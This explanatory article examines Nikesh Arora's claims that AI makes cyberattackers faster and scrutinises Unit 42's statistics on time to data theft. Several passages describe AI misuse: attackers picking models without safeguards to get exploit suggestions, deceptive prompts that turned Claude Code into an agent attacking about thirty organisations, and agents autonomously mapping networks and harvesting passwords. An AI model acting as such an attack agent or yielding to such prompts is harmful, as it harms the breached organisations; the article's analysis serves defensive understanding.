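# Nikesh Arora on attackers' use of AI and the shrinking time to breach

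## What does Nikesh Arora say AI does for attackers?

Nikesh Arora is the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company that began by making firewalls and now sells most kinds of security products. He spent about a decade at Google, where he was chief business officer, then became president and chief operating officer of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and joined Palo Alto Networks in 2018. By November 2024, the company's market value had risen under him from about $18 billion to $127 billion, according to Albergotti (2024) in *Silicon Valley veteran Nikesh Arora on tech’s role in government*.

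Arora has told investors, journalists and conference audiences since 2023 that AI could help attackers, and since early 2025 that it helps them mainly by making them faster. He argues that attackers now need hours or minutes to break in and steal data, while most organisations still need days to notice. Many of his numbers come from Unit 42, his company's threat-research and incident-response team, which publishes a yearly report on its cases. Incident response means investigating, containing and repairing a break-in after an organisation calls for help.

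### The stages of a break-in

Attackers usually start with reconnaissance, finding out who works at the target, what software it runs and which of its machines face the internet. They then need a way in, such as phishing, in which a message tricks an employee into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Meerah Rajavel, the chief information officer of Palo Alto Networks, argues in Greylock's *Gen AI Present and Future* that generative AI has made phishing far more convincing and extended it beyond email to voice and video.

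Attackers can also get in by exploitation, which means using a flaw in software to make it do something its makers never intended. Many flaws are publicly known, and each of these gets a number in a shared catalogue, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. The software's maker normally issues a fix, but organisations can take weeks or months to install it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before any fix exists.

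Initial access is the moment an attacker first gets into the victim's systems. The first machine rarely holds much of value, so attackers tend to move on to others, collecting passwords and permissions as they go. Exfiltration, the copying of data out of those systems, comes near the end. Some attackers then threaten to publish the data. Ransomware gangs may also encrypt the victim's files and demand money for the key.

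People who argue about the speed of attacks do not always mean the same measure. Breakout time runs from initial access to the attacker's first move to another machine. Time to exfiltration runs from the initial compromise to confirmed data theft. Dwell time is how long an attacker is inside before the victim notices. Time to detect and respond is how long defenders take to notice an intrusion and contain it. Because cases vary widely, analysts tend to report either the median, with half the cases below it and half above, or the first quartile, the value below which the fastest quarter of cases fall. The choice matters because the same set of break-ins could have a median of two days and a first quartile of one hour.

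### The argument of early 2025

Arora explained his reasoning at length in *Palo Alto Networks's Nikesh Arora*, an early 2025 episode of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, asked him which dangers from AI were real and which were academic. He answered that one real danger was attackers using language models to attack faster, and that this was already happening.

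Arora began with the models available to attackers. Developers spend money on safeguards that make their models refuse harmful requests, but not every model has them. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had about 3,000 models by his count, and an attacker can pick one without safeguards. Such a model will suggest ways to exploit a known flaw. If the first attempts fail, the attacker can describe what happened and the model will suggest something else to try. The attacker spends less time stuck, which "reduces your mean time to attack and exfiltrate data". Both examples are about getting in. He gave none of how AI helps an attacker once inside, although his claim also covers stealing data.

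Arora then cites an old complaint in the security industry, that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders have to succeed every time. He applies this to data. An attacker may need only a little information about the target, but the defender needs logs from every system in the company to spot the unusual activity that reveals an attack. And if AI has shortened the attack, the defence has to become just as quick.

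The other host, Pat Grady, asked whether AI was then helping attackers more than defenders. "We can always sell our book," Arora said, adding that he thought users of XSIAM, his company's security operations software, could keep up. But not everybody had it, he said, so AI might, for now, just have made attacking much faster.

Arora also forecast that in five years everything would happen in real time. Hostile AI agents could attack any company that had not fully secured itself, while defending agents would patrol the company's systems to check that every entry point was secure. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a series of actions with little human direction. He called this a "battle of the agents" and claimed only that it was possible. Companies would first have to put their data through "a serious upheaval".

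### How the claim changed

Two years earlier he had been much more tentative. In May 2023 he was still calling attacks made with AI a "potential threat", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Generative AI will favor those with strong data sets* (2023). By November he saw "some evidence" that attackers were starting to use generative AI to make their attacks more sophisticated, as he told investors in Palo Alto Networks' *Q1 2024 Earnings Call* (2023) (the company's fiscal year begins in August). On the same call he described a case in which attackers took 2.4 terabytes of data in 14 hours (corrected to four in the transcript), but he did not connect the speed of the theft to generative AI.

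In 2024 the emphasis shifted to the speed of attacks, still with little mention of AI. In the opening remarks of Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), held in May, the company told investors that attackers could now get in, find valuable data and take it within hours, while victims took days and weeks to discover and stop them. It acknowledged that this was not new. When Albergotti suggested to Arora that November that AI was not yet a huge problem in offensive hacking, Arora did not dispute this. He worried about a later stage, when models could infer things they had never learned, and about who would then have access to them.

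In Palo Alto Networks' *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (13 February 2025), Arora said there were "tangible signs" that attackers were using AI to speed up their work. He cited Google's finding that attackers could use generative AI to produce malicious code more quickly, improve scripts and evade detection. He added that others were using it for reconnaissance.

Arora's tone changed that autumn. On 19 November, he opened Palo Alto Networks' *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) by telling investors that "AI hackers aren't a future threat, they're here now". Days earlier, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had disclosed an espionage campaign that an AI agent had largely run. Arora called the case a turning point and proof that attackers were already using agents at scale. He said attackers could already attack fast, but he described faster data theft as still to come, saying they "will be able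 to exfiltrate faster".

Three months later, on 17 February 2026, Arora gave figures for the speed of attacks. "End-to-end attacks are now four times faster than a year ago," he said, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Palo Alto Networks Q2 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). He also said that in nearly a quarter of cases, attackers had broken in and taken data in under an hour. He took both figures from Unit 42 and used them to show that attackers were "moving at machine speed". The passage was about AI agents spreading through companies, but he did not explicitly say that AI had caused the fourfold change.

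Mythos is an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Palo Alto Networks' Nikesh Arora is building a defense* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Arora's team ran an unreleased version on Palo Alto Networks' own systems in April 2026. It found weaknesses at a speed and scale that convinced him cybersecurity had changed permanently. He told Garfinkle that Mythos was also "the best marketing moment for the cybersecurity industry in history". Companies he called about security used to treat him like an insurance salesman, but now their chief executives wanted to talk to him.

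In Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), on 2 June, he said that models like Mythos could carry out an entire attack on their own, and could find and weaponise flaws in minutes where people had needed months. In February he had been describing the time to exfiltration, which does not include finding a flaw because that happens before initial access. For the later stages, he cited an exercise in which Unit 42's researchers simulated a ransomware attack, from entry to data theft, in 25 minutes. He said the world had three to six months before such systems became more capable hackers globally. He expected that within a few years agents would scan, write their own exploits and run whole campaigns with no human involved.

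On 1 September, in Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Arora named three changes from the previous six months. Two of them, the arrival of agents that work unsupervised for long periods and the spread of models that companies can download and run themselves, mostly give defenders more to protect. The third, Mythos, concerned attackers. He said it had moved the problem "from visibility to velocity", so that a company now has to find its weak spots before someone else uses them and respond at machine speed. Old flaws and misconfigurations used to be fairly safe because a human needed months to uncover them.

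Arora made his most recent and most optimistic statement at Fortune Brainstorm AI, a conference in San Francisco, on 7 December 2026. He said that more attacks were under way than ever before and that Mythos's abilities were now "commonplace in every model that's out there". By his own account, the window he had described in June had closed when he had predicted. *$375 billion CEO vouches for AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Even the average hacker has become very smart because they're using AI." His company had recently caught a single hacker using an open-source model to target 19 companies at once. Yet he said people "shouldn't be scared at all", and when the interviewer asked who was ahead, he answered, "I think the defenders are winning."

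His reason is based on what attackers want. Some want a trophy, some want money, and some want to shut something down on behalf of a state. In two of those three cases, he said, "things go back to normal". Only a state that wants chaos is really trying to harm its victim. This argument is about how most attacks end, so it could be true even if attackers were faster than defenders at every stage. When the interviewer remarked that he was very positive for a security man, he joked that the AI laboratories had taken over the gloomy part, "so I'm flipping sides".

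### What he wants defenders to do

In September 2026, Arora told CNBC that a slowdown in AI was "unrealistic" and doubted that the United States and China would coordinate (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’*). He had given Sequoia Capital's hosts a reason for such doubts the year before, saying that governments might be able to monitor a $500 billion computing cluster, but that if a first-rate model cost $20 million, the laboratory could be anywhere and nobody would find it. Defenders therefore have to respond, and many of their existing systems are old. In remarks to CNBC relayed by OODA Loop, Arora valued the security infrastructure that companies must now overhaul at roughly $1 trillion.

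Arora would start with the security budget. He told Sequoia Capital that traditional security has been about 95 per cent prevention at the border and five per cent detection and remediation, meaning finding intruders and repairing the damage. "Don't spend all your money in protection," he told an audience in San Francisco in December 2025, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks CEO says AI demands a new focus*. A firewall stops only what it can recognise, which excludes zero-days, and the harm in a breach comes from whatever gets through.

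To catch that, a defender has to know what normal activity looks like. Arora gave Albergotti the example of an employee who logs in one morning and tries to download five terabytes to a personal server. He also described the SolarWinds attack, in which state-backed hackers tampered with SolarWinds' product to reach its many customers. Palo Alto Networks' monitoring detected that the company's copy was trying to contact the outside world, which it normally never did, and blocked it. SolarWinds insisted that nothing was wrong, and only a later outside investigation established that hackers had got in.

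Spotting such things requires all the data in one place, so Arora's advice also supports his company's sales strategy. Most large organisations buy security tools from many vendors, and an attack that crosses laptops, networks and cloud services leaves a little evidence in each. Arora wants customers to move everything onto a single platform, which he calls "platformization", because passing information between separate products takes time that defenders no longer have. In February 2025 he cited a study by his company and IBM in which organisations that had done this took 72 fewer days to detect an incident and 84 fewer to contain it.

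On the February 2026 call, Arora said that 90 per cent of the breaches in Unit 42's research were preventable and resulted from basic gaps in visibility and controls. That figure seems to support better prevention, which is slightly at odds with his advice on spending. He used it to argue for the platform, which is supposed to both close the gaps and catch intruders.

The aim of all this is to respond faster. In August 2023, in Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), he said that the industry took four to six days on average to fix an attack, that this was "not acceptable", and that it had to fall to minutes. He made this demand before he had much to say about attackers' use of AI. By February 2026 he was comparing four days with one minute. In Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Becomes an Afterthought* (2026), he explained that his company had stopped waiting for a problem to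 appear and started analysing all data as it arrived.

It is not entirely clear whether the minute covers detection alone or detection and response together. That article gives it for both, while the summary that Palo Alto Networks published with the podcast episode behind the article gives it for detection alone. His claim for customers is more modest. On the February call he said that over 60 per cent of those who had deployed XSIAM were dealing with incidents in under ten minutes on average. In September he compared that figure with a simulated AI-driven attack that took under 30 minutes and an industry standard response of four days.

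No human team can work that fast, so the last part of the remedy is to defend with AI. In November 2025 he predicted that "the only effective countermeasure against hacker AI will be our own AI agents", and launched a product, AgentiX, to supply them. In June 2026 he reported that early access to the newest models had let his company do a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into one's own systems) in less than three weeks.

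Arora acknowledged on the June call that the models raise false alarms, with error rates that often reach 25 per cent. Having a person check each alarm would remove the speed, he said, but without checks, one wrong decision to block something can take down a company's production network around the world. He proposed better data from sensors in live traffic as the solution at the time.

By December Arora was recommending caution about "letting agents have agency just yet", since they still give different answers to slightly different versions of the same question. He does not think human supervision solves this, because with 10,000 agents running overnight, somebody ends up clicking through every approval in the morning. He wants AI to supervise the agents instead. To build that supervising AI, Palo Alto Networks agreed in November 2026 to pay $4.5 billion in shares for Applied Compute, a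 start-up that trains and runs open-weight models.

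## What do Unit 42's figures show about the speed of data theft?

Unit 42's *Incident Response Report 2024* (2024) illustrates how quickly attackers can steal data with a timeline of one attack by criminals using the Black Basta ransomware. The victim's security team was asleep for most of it. The attackers got in half an hour after sending a phishing email, and an hour later they were raising their permissions. They started copying data out eight hours after the email, so the time to exfiltration, measured from entry to the start of copying, was about seven and a half hours. They launched the ransomware about five and a half hours after the copying began.

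The table combines that report with Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025) and *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Unit 42 publishes each report in February, and each mainly covers the previous year.

| Year of incident | Median time to exfiltration | First quartile | Share under one hour | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 days | under 15 hours | – | 26.5 days |
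| 2023 | 2 days | – | – | 13 days |
| 2024 | about 2 days | 285 minutes | 19% | 7 days |
| 2025 | 2 days | 72 minutes | 22% | – |

In 2023, about 45 per cent of thefts also came within a day of the compromise.

The fastest quarter of thefts became four times faster between 2024 and 2025, but the median time to data theft stayed at two days. The median had fallen from nine days to two between 2021 and 2023.

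### What became four times faster

The first quartile can fall this far without moving the median. Suppose, for example, that Unit 42 investigated eight thefts in each of two years.

| | Times to exfiltration, in hours | First quartile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year A | 0.5, 4, 5.5, 40, 56, 90, 150, 300 | 4.75 hours (285 minutes) | 48 hours |
| Year B | 0.5, 0.9, 1.5, 40, 56, 90, 150, 300 | 1.2 hours (72 minutes) | 48 hours |

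With eight values, the first quartile is the midpoint of the second and third, and the median is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth. Only two of the eight thefts are faster in year B, yet the first quartile falls to a quarter of its previous value. The other six thefts, including the fastest, take as long as before.

The real change may have been almost as narrow. In 2024, 19 per cent of thefts took less than an hour, so at least 19 per cent took less than 72 minutes. In 2025 the share under 72 minutes was 25 per cent, a rise of at most six percentage points. The first quartile could fall so far because few of the 2024 thefts took between one and five hours, so a small number of extra fast cases was enough to move it from one end of that range to the other. This is a much smaller change than a general fourfold speed-up, but it is still bad news for defenders, who have very little time to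 react to a theft that takes an hour.

Arora dropped this distinction in February 2026 when he said that "end-to-end attacks" were four times faster. The headline of Palo Alto Networks' blog post *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) also omits it, ending with "Attacks Now 4x Faster". Further down, the post limits the 72 minutes to "the fastest cases" but leaves out the two-day median. Even that wording is slightly inaccurate, because 72 minutes is the upper limit of the fastest quarter and most thefts in that quarter took less than an hour. The company used to advertise the median. Its *Every Second Matters* (2024), a summary for security executives published that November, leads with the two-day figure.

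Arora's other figure, that attackers took data in under an hour in nearly a quarter of cases, is closer to Unit 42's finding of 22 per cent, up from 19. Unit 42's figure is presumably a share of the cases in which it timed the theft, not of all the break-ins it investigated, because it is consistent with a first quartile of 72 minutes.

The broader claim that attackers now steal data in hours, not days, is true of some thefts but not of the typical one. Unit 42 wrote in its 2024 report that attackers "sometimes" begin to steal data within hours, but the median time was about two days in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

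The speed of data theft also depends on the kind of attack. In cases without extortion, the median time to data theft was under one day in both 2022 and 2023, though Unit 42 had expected extortion cases to be the fastest. Its investigators were not sure why, but suggested that some of these attackers want only the data and so have less to do.

The examples Unit 42 chose in 2025 to illustrate attackers' speed are mostly from the middle of the range. One group took 500 gigabytes from a municipal government within seven hours of getting in. Another attacker guessed its way into a university's remote-access account, stole data and deployed ransomware within 18 hours. Both were much faster than the median of two days, but neither was in the fastest quarter of that year's thefts.

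Unit 42 gives the median time to data theft only in whole days, so a speed-up that would support Arora might not appear in the table. A fall from 2.4 to 1.6 days, for example, would cut the median by a third, but both figures would round to two.

### Which cases the figures cover

All of these thefts happened to organisations that called Unit 42 for help. Unit 42 says each incident had escalated until the client's security team needed backup. The figures therefore leave out attacks that a company's own staff dealt with, that nobody noticed, or that other firms investigated.

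For the 2026 report, Unit 42 used more than 750 cases from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. The victims ranged from organisations with fewer than 50 staff to some with more than 100,000. They were headquartered in over 50 countries, but about 65 per cent were American. Unit 42 acknowledges that it increasingly works for larger organisations with more mature security. It also says it emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends, which for some topics meant using a smaller part of the data. It does not say whether speed was one of those topics. If it was, the selection could favour fast attacks, since speed is one of the trends the report covers.

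Unit 42 says its speed figures compare calendar year 2024 with calendar year 2025, but the sample ends in September 2025. The 2025 figure therefore covers either nine months of that year or the whole sample, which includes the last three months of 2024. Those three months were also in the previous report's sample. Counting the same cases in both years would tend to make the years look more alike, so the overlap probably doesn't exaggerate the speed-up.

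The caseload also changed, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. The previous report drew on more than 500 cases over 15 months, from October 2023 to December 2024, and about 80 per cent of those victims were American. The number of cases per month then nearly doubled, from roughly 33 to roughly 62, and many more of the victims were outside the United States. Some of the difference between the two years could come from different clients.

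The fall in the first quartile could also come from a change in the mix of thefts. Unit 42 describes an especially quick kind in the later web edition of its 2024 report, *Incident Response Report* (2025). In 2023 a criminal group exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a program that organisations use to transfer files. The files the group wanted were already on the server it broke into, so it did not have to search the victim's network and could automate the theft. If a caseload contains more thefts like that, the first quartile will fall even if every other attacker works at the same pace as before. A breakdown of the 2025 times by type of attack would help to rule this out, but Unit 42 does not give one.

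The report also doesn't say how many thefts Unit 42 timed. The two-day median cannot cover all 750 cases, although the report describes it as covering "the full dataset", because many cases involved no theft. Even among extortion cases in 2025, attackers stole data in only 57 per cent. In the web edition of the 2024 report, Unit 42 says that 49 per cent of its clients in 2023 knew or had to assume that someone had compromised their information. Investigators can time a theft only if enough evidence survives to date both the break-in and the copying, which would reduce the number further.

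The missing count of timed thefts matters because the change was small. If Unit 42 had usable times for 200 thefts in 2025, a rise of six percentage points would be about 12 attacks, which a single busy criminal group could account for. With several hundred timed thefts, it would be harder to attribute the change to chance or to one group.

### How better detection could change the figures

Time to exfiltration covers only attacks in which the attacker stole data, so it leaves out intruders whom defenders caught first. Slow attackers are the most likely to be caught, because they give defenders more time to find them. Better detection can therefore lower the average time to exfiltration even if attackers are not working any faster.

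In the invented example, suppose defenders in year A had discovered the slowest intruder before the theft at 300 hours. Seven thefts would remain, and the median time to theft would fall from 48 hours to 40, even though no attacker had sped up and the defenders had done better.

The median time to exfiltration fell from nine days in 2021 to two in 2023, and some of that fall could be because defenders prevented slow thefts. Victims have been noticing intruders sooner, and the median dwell time fell from 26.5 days in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and seven in 2024. A company that finds an intruder after 13 days rather than 26 can prevent a theft that would have taken place on day 20.

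Unit 42 has some evidence that its clients are stopping more attacks early. It classifies a case as a "network intrusion" when the break-in is the only malicious activity it can find. In its 2025 report, Unit 42 called the growth of this category good news because it suggested that at least some clients were calling before attackers could achieve anything else. Between the 2025 and 2026 reports, the category grew again, from 23 to 34 per cent of cases in North America and from 30 to 47 per cent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If Unit 42 still defines the category the same way, a growing share of its cases are break-ins that ended before any theft.

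But dwell times can fall without better detection, because a ransomware gang ends its own dwell time when it locks the victim's files and demands money. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Mandiant, another incident-response firm, attributed a similar fall in its own 2023 figures largely to a higher proportion of ransomware cases. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Intrusion Detection Time at an All-Time Low*, a Mandiant consultant said of the 2022 figures that some attackers want victims to notice them quickly so that they pay quickly. Palo Alto Networks' *Today's Attack Trends* (2024) suggests only that defenders "may" be improving. If dwell time fell because attackers announced themselves earlier, the change would not have prevented many slow thefts.

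Prevented thefts could also explain the latest change. Suppose there were 100 thefts in 2024, of which 19 took less than an hour. If defenders had stopped 14 of the slowest, those 19 would make up 22 per cent of the remaining 86, which is the share that Unit 42 reported for 2025, without any attacker becoming faster. The first quartile would fall too, although the published figures do not show how far.

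But the median would also have fallen. With 86 thefts left, it would lie between the 43rd and 44th fastest of the original 100. About 45 per cent of thefts in 2023 took less than a day, so if the 2024 thefts followed a similar pattern, the new median would be less than a day, whereas Unit 42 reported a median of two days. Prevented thefts could plausibly explain part of the earlier fall in the median, but they do not fit the 2025 figures well unless something else, such as more slow cases, kept the median up. An increase in very fast thefts fits better, whether because attackers worked faster or because Unit 42 saw more thefts of kinds that are always quick.

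The dwell times also support a part of Arora's argument that does not depend on any recent speed-up. In 2024 the median intruder went unnoticed for seven days, while the median time to data theft was about two days. Dwell time includes intrusions without theft, so the difference between the medians is not the typical delay between theft and discovery. The medians do suggest that many victims discovered the attacker only after the data had gone. The 2026 report gives no dwell time for 2025, so Unit 42's figures do not show whether defenders have since caught up.

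## How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Some news coverage credited AI outright with the fall to 72 minutes, as in BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*. Unit 42 encourages this reading in its 2026 report, where it writes that AI shortens the time from access to impact, adds that "this speed shift is measurable", and notes that the fastest thefts became four times as fast. But that figure doesn't show what made attackers faster. Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, so Unit 42 cannot simply compare AI-assisted thefts with the others.

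### Where AI could save time

Unit 42 describes AI saving attackers time at almost every stage of an attack. Most of these stages come before entry or after the theft, so the 72-minute figure doesn't cover them.

| Stage | When it happens | Support for the claim that AI saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | mostly before entry, some after | inference for 2025, cases from 2026 |
| Phishing and impersonation | before entry | inference and a few cases |
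| Use of newly published flaws | mostly before entry | a measurement of scanning, with no link to AI |
| Scripting | mostly after entry | cases |
| Extortion | mostly after the theft | cases |

For reconnaissance, Unit 42 says that AI lets attackers examine hundreds of targets in parallel and then concentrate on the weak ones. The best evidence for this is a case Unit 42 described in July 2026, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker had set up an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agent accidentally exposed its home directory to the internet, so investigators could read the hacker's instructions, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. The agent had been finding targets and starting attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from flaws that the hacker exploited by hand.

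The claims about phishing are weaker. In its 2025 report, Unit 42 says that language models imitate corporate emails with "unprecedented accuracy" and so make phishing succeed more often, but it gives no success rates. A proper test would send AI-written and human-written messages to comparable groups of employees, count how many people each kind fooled, and record how long each took to prepare.

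An attack by the criminal group ShinyHunters shows why it matters when timing starts. An incident responder quoting Unit 42's figures described the attack in remarks published by Truth in IT. The group used an AI imitation of a voice to trick a company's help desk. It then obtained an account with access to the programming interface of Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records, and was downloading thousands of records within 40 seconds. AI helped the group get in, but the download was that fast because the account allowed bulk downloads. A good human impersonator who got the same account could have stolen the data just as quickly.

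The most quoted figure about new flaws is that attackers start scanning for them within 15 minutes of their announcement. Unit 42 places it in the AI section of its 2026 report, without a date, a method or any evidence that the scanners used AI. Scanning means sending a short request to many internet addresses to see which run the vulnerable software. An ordinary program can watch the CVE list and do this without a language model. AI is more likely to help with the next step, comparing the fixed software with the old version to find the flaw, then writing code to exploit it. Unit 42 says attackers are automating that step too, but the 15-minute figure covers only the time until scanning starts.

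Scripting is the stage most likely to have affected the 72-minute figure, because attackers do much of it after they get in. In one ransomware case, Unit 42 recovered scripts that had spread the attack across hundreds of systems. The scripts had unusually thorough comments and several variants made from one template, so AI may have written them, but a careful programmer could have too. In another, an insider used the company's own AI assistant to research its systems and write a script for disrupting them. Neither case includes a figure for how long the same work would have taken without AI.

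In Unit 42's extortion cases, the attackers were mostly saving themselves labour. Its negotiators noticed one gang replying with very consistent grammar and timing, as if from templates or a model. In another case, a thief who had already taken the data but had no plan for collecting money had a language model write one, then recorded a threat video in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script off a screen.

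### The 25-minute simulation

Unit 42 tried to measure AI's effect on a whole attack. Its researchers simulated a ransomware attack using generative AI at every stage and went from compromise to data theft in 25 minutes. They compared this with the median in Unit 42's real cases, about two days, and concluded that AI had made the attack about 100 times faster. The 2025 report notes that these are "lab-based results". Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025), a company blog post from May, omits that caveat and calls the result "a 100x increase in speed, powered entirely by AI".

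The comparison is weak because the two-day median comes from real criminals in companies' networks, not from the same attack run without AI. Criminals may sleep, wait for a colleague, move slowly to avoid setting off an alarm, or spend a day looking for the files they want. All of that time counts towards the median, and a team running an exercise can skip most of it. Skilled researchers without AI would probably also have finished the exercise in much less than two days. To isolate the effect of AI, comparable teams would have to attack the same test network with and without it.

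Comparing the simulation with the median also makes the gain look larger. A quarter of real thefts in 2024 took less than 285 minutes, which is about 11 times as long as the simulation's 25 minutes. Nearly a fifth took less than an hour, which is only 2.4 times as long. Unit 42 also describes a 2024 case, with no mention of AI, in which the criminal group Muddled Libra tricked a help desk and controlled a highly privileged account within 40 minutes.

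The exercise shows that a skilled team using AI throughout can complete an attack in 25 minutes, but it cannot show how much time AI saved.

### What attackers did with agents

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was the first prominent case in which an AI agent did most of the work. The attackers used deceptive prompts to turn Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against nearly thirty organisations, and got into some of them, according to CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack*. HSToday's *Chinese state hackers weaponized AI to launch dozens of autonomous cyberattacks* gives Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per target. At its peak, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second.

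The campaign came to light in September 2025, the last month of cases covered by Unit 42's 2026 report, so it can explain little or none of the fall to 72 minutes. The cases from 2026 came later and are evidence of what AI has since made possible.

In August 2026, Sam Rubin, the senior vice president in charge of Unit 42, told reporters that an attacker had used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in under ten hours. He estimated that this would have taken at least ten days before AI (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). A week later, Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* described what appears to be the same intrusion, but it reported more than 50 techniques rather than 50 applications and estimated that people would have needed around two weeks. These estimates imply that AI made the work at least 24 to 34 times faster. They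 come from experienced investigators, but nobody timed people doing the same job.

The account does explain how the agents saved time. Once the attacker was inside, one agent mapped the company's internal services while others searched its code for passwords. Those passwords gave access to the system where the company stored its administrators' credentials. An agent could read one tool's output and start the next step immediately, while a person would have had to stop and think. The human attacker still set the goals and made the important decisions.

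Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, objects that the only evidence for attributing the attack to AI is what the extortionist told Unit 42's negotiators. This is overstated, because Unit 42 also lists technical signs, including parallel calls to several models and structured notes that agents passed to each other. But Cornelißen is right that Unit 42 first called the case a ransomware attack and corrected this the next day. The attacker demanded money, but Unit 42 describes no encryption of files.

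The attacks on at least 19 organisations, which Arora cited in December, show a different kind of gain. The attackers used Cairn, an open-source framework in which a model repeatedly picks an action, runs it and records the result. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team attacked all 19 within two weeks, and found that the attackers got access or data at ten.

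Some individual operations took 20 minutes, but others took more than 50 hours, which is slower than the median theft in Unit 42's yearly figures. The agents also had human help, as one task came with shared passwords that somebody had gathered beforehand. Unit 42 concluded that AI had raised the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. A gain in volume would hardly affect the median time to exfiltration, because if one person runs 19 intrusions at once and each takes two days, the median is still two days.

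The most direct comparison between people and AI in real attacks is from November 2026. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) studied campaigns in which people broke into web servers and then handed over to an agent. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds for people and 1.4 seconds for the agent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*. This 17-fold difference is a measurement, unlike the estimates for the ten-hour intrusion. But the people and the agents did different jobs. The people chose the objectives and got the first foothold, which may involve more thought per command.

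An attack can take days even when the gaps between commands are short. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* equates the 1.4 seconds with the finding that one agent ran 800 commands in 140 minutes. That averages one command every 10.5 seconds, so the agent must have paused or worked more slowly for part of the time. Those 140 minutes were spread over two days, and another campaign lasted 12 days. In an intrusion described in Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS*, the attackers' software made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, but the whole operation took 16 days. Other attacks are quick from start to finish. Microsoft found that AI-assisted intruders had reached an internet provider's subscriber records within seven minutes, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026).

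### The forecast about Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic brought Palo Alto Networks and other large technology companies together to find and fix software flaws with Mythos. Unit 42 estimated at the time that attackers would have the same abilities within a year. "Well, here we are five months later," Rubin said in August, "and we're starting to see the early waves of this threat in the wild." His colleague Sherrod DeGrippo said more cautiously that attackers were using AI at every stage, but still "piece by piece by piece", and that fully agentic attacks were not far off.

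The cases from that autumn only partly bear out the forecast, which concerned Mythos's skill with software flaws. The ten-hour intrusion needed no new flaw, and the attackers who used Cairn relied on weak passwords, exposed cloud services and old, published flaws. Dekel and Fakterman's agents also used familiar tools. These cases show that attackers had learned to hand long stretches of work to agents, but not that they could find new flaws as Mythos does. Arora said in December that Mythos's abilities are now "commonplace", but he was referring to the models, and attackers may not yet be using everything the models can do.

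AI may help attackers less with compiled code, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software. Frontier models' gains were much smaller on such code in Unit 42's own tests that April, according to VPN Central's *AI-powered exploitation could erase the patch window defenders rely on*. Open-source software, whose code anybody can read, is more exposed.

### Other explanations

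The median fell most between 2021 and 2023, too early for AI to explain most of the drop, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. Palo Alto Networks' May 2025 blog post nonetheless lists this drop among the shifts "following the introduction of AI technologies". In early 2025, Unit 42 was still calling attackers' use of generative AI "more evolutionary than revolutionary", but it says they moved from experimenting with AI to using it routinely that year.

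In the same report, Unit 42 credits two developments besides generative AI. One is ordinary automation, which uses scripts and toolkits to carry out fixed steps without a model. The other is ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers supply ransomware to other criminals, usually for a share of the takings. Criminals who get a working kit and instructions don't have to build anything, so they can move quickly from the first day. Both developments could have made attackers faster before 2023 and after.

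Victims' systems have also changed. More companies now keep their data in online applications such as Salesforce, and data from these applications was relevant to 6 per cent of Unit 42's cases in 2022, 18 per cent in 2024 and 23 per cent in 2025. As the ShinyHunters case shows, a thief with the right account can start copying data from them almost immediately. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of cases involving such data rose by five percentage points, while the share of thefts taking under 72 minutes rose by at most six. Unit 42 does not connect the two, and the percentages are shares of different sets of cases. But a few more thefts from online applications could have produced much of the rise in fast thefts without any attacker using AI.

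Unit 42 also found that preventable gaps, such as accounts with too many permissions, had materially helped the attacker in over 90 per cent of breaches. Attackers got in by identity-based techniques, such as using stolen logins, in 65 per cent of cases. An intruder with a valid password for an account that can access everything doesn't need AI to be fast. Such gaps help to explain why attacks are quick, but they explain a speed-up only if they became worse. They also make AI more useful to attackers. The agents in the ten-hour intrusion were fast because they could find passwords in the code. The only company defence that Unit 42 credits with stopping them was a strict rule on code changes, which kept them from planting a backdoor.

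Unit 42 explains the shortage of direct evidence by saying that much AI use happens on attackers' own machines, where investigators cannot see it. If an attacker asks a model for a script and runs it, the victim's logs may show only the script. A count of visible AI cases would therefore be too low, perhaps by a lot. But the same limited visibility makes it hard for Unit 42 to know that AI use had become routine. Its 2026 report also describes attackers as "still early in their adoption" of AI.

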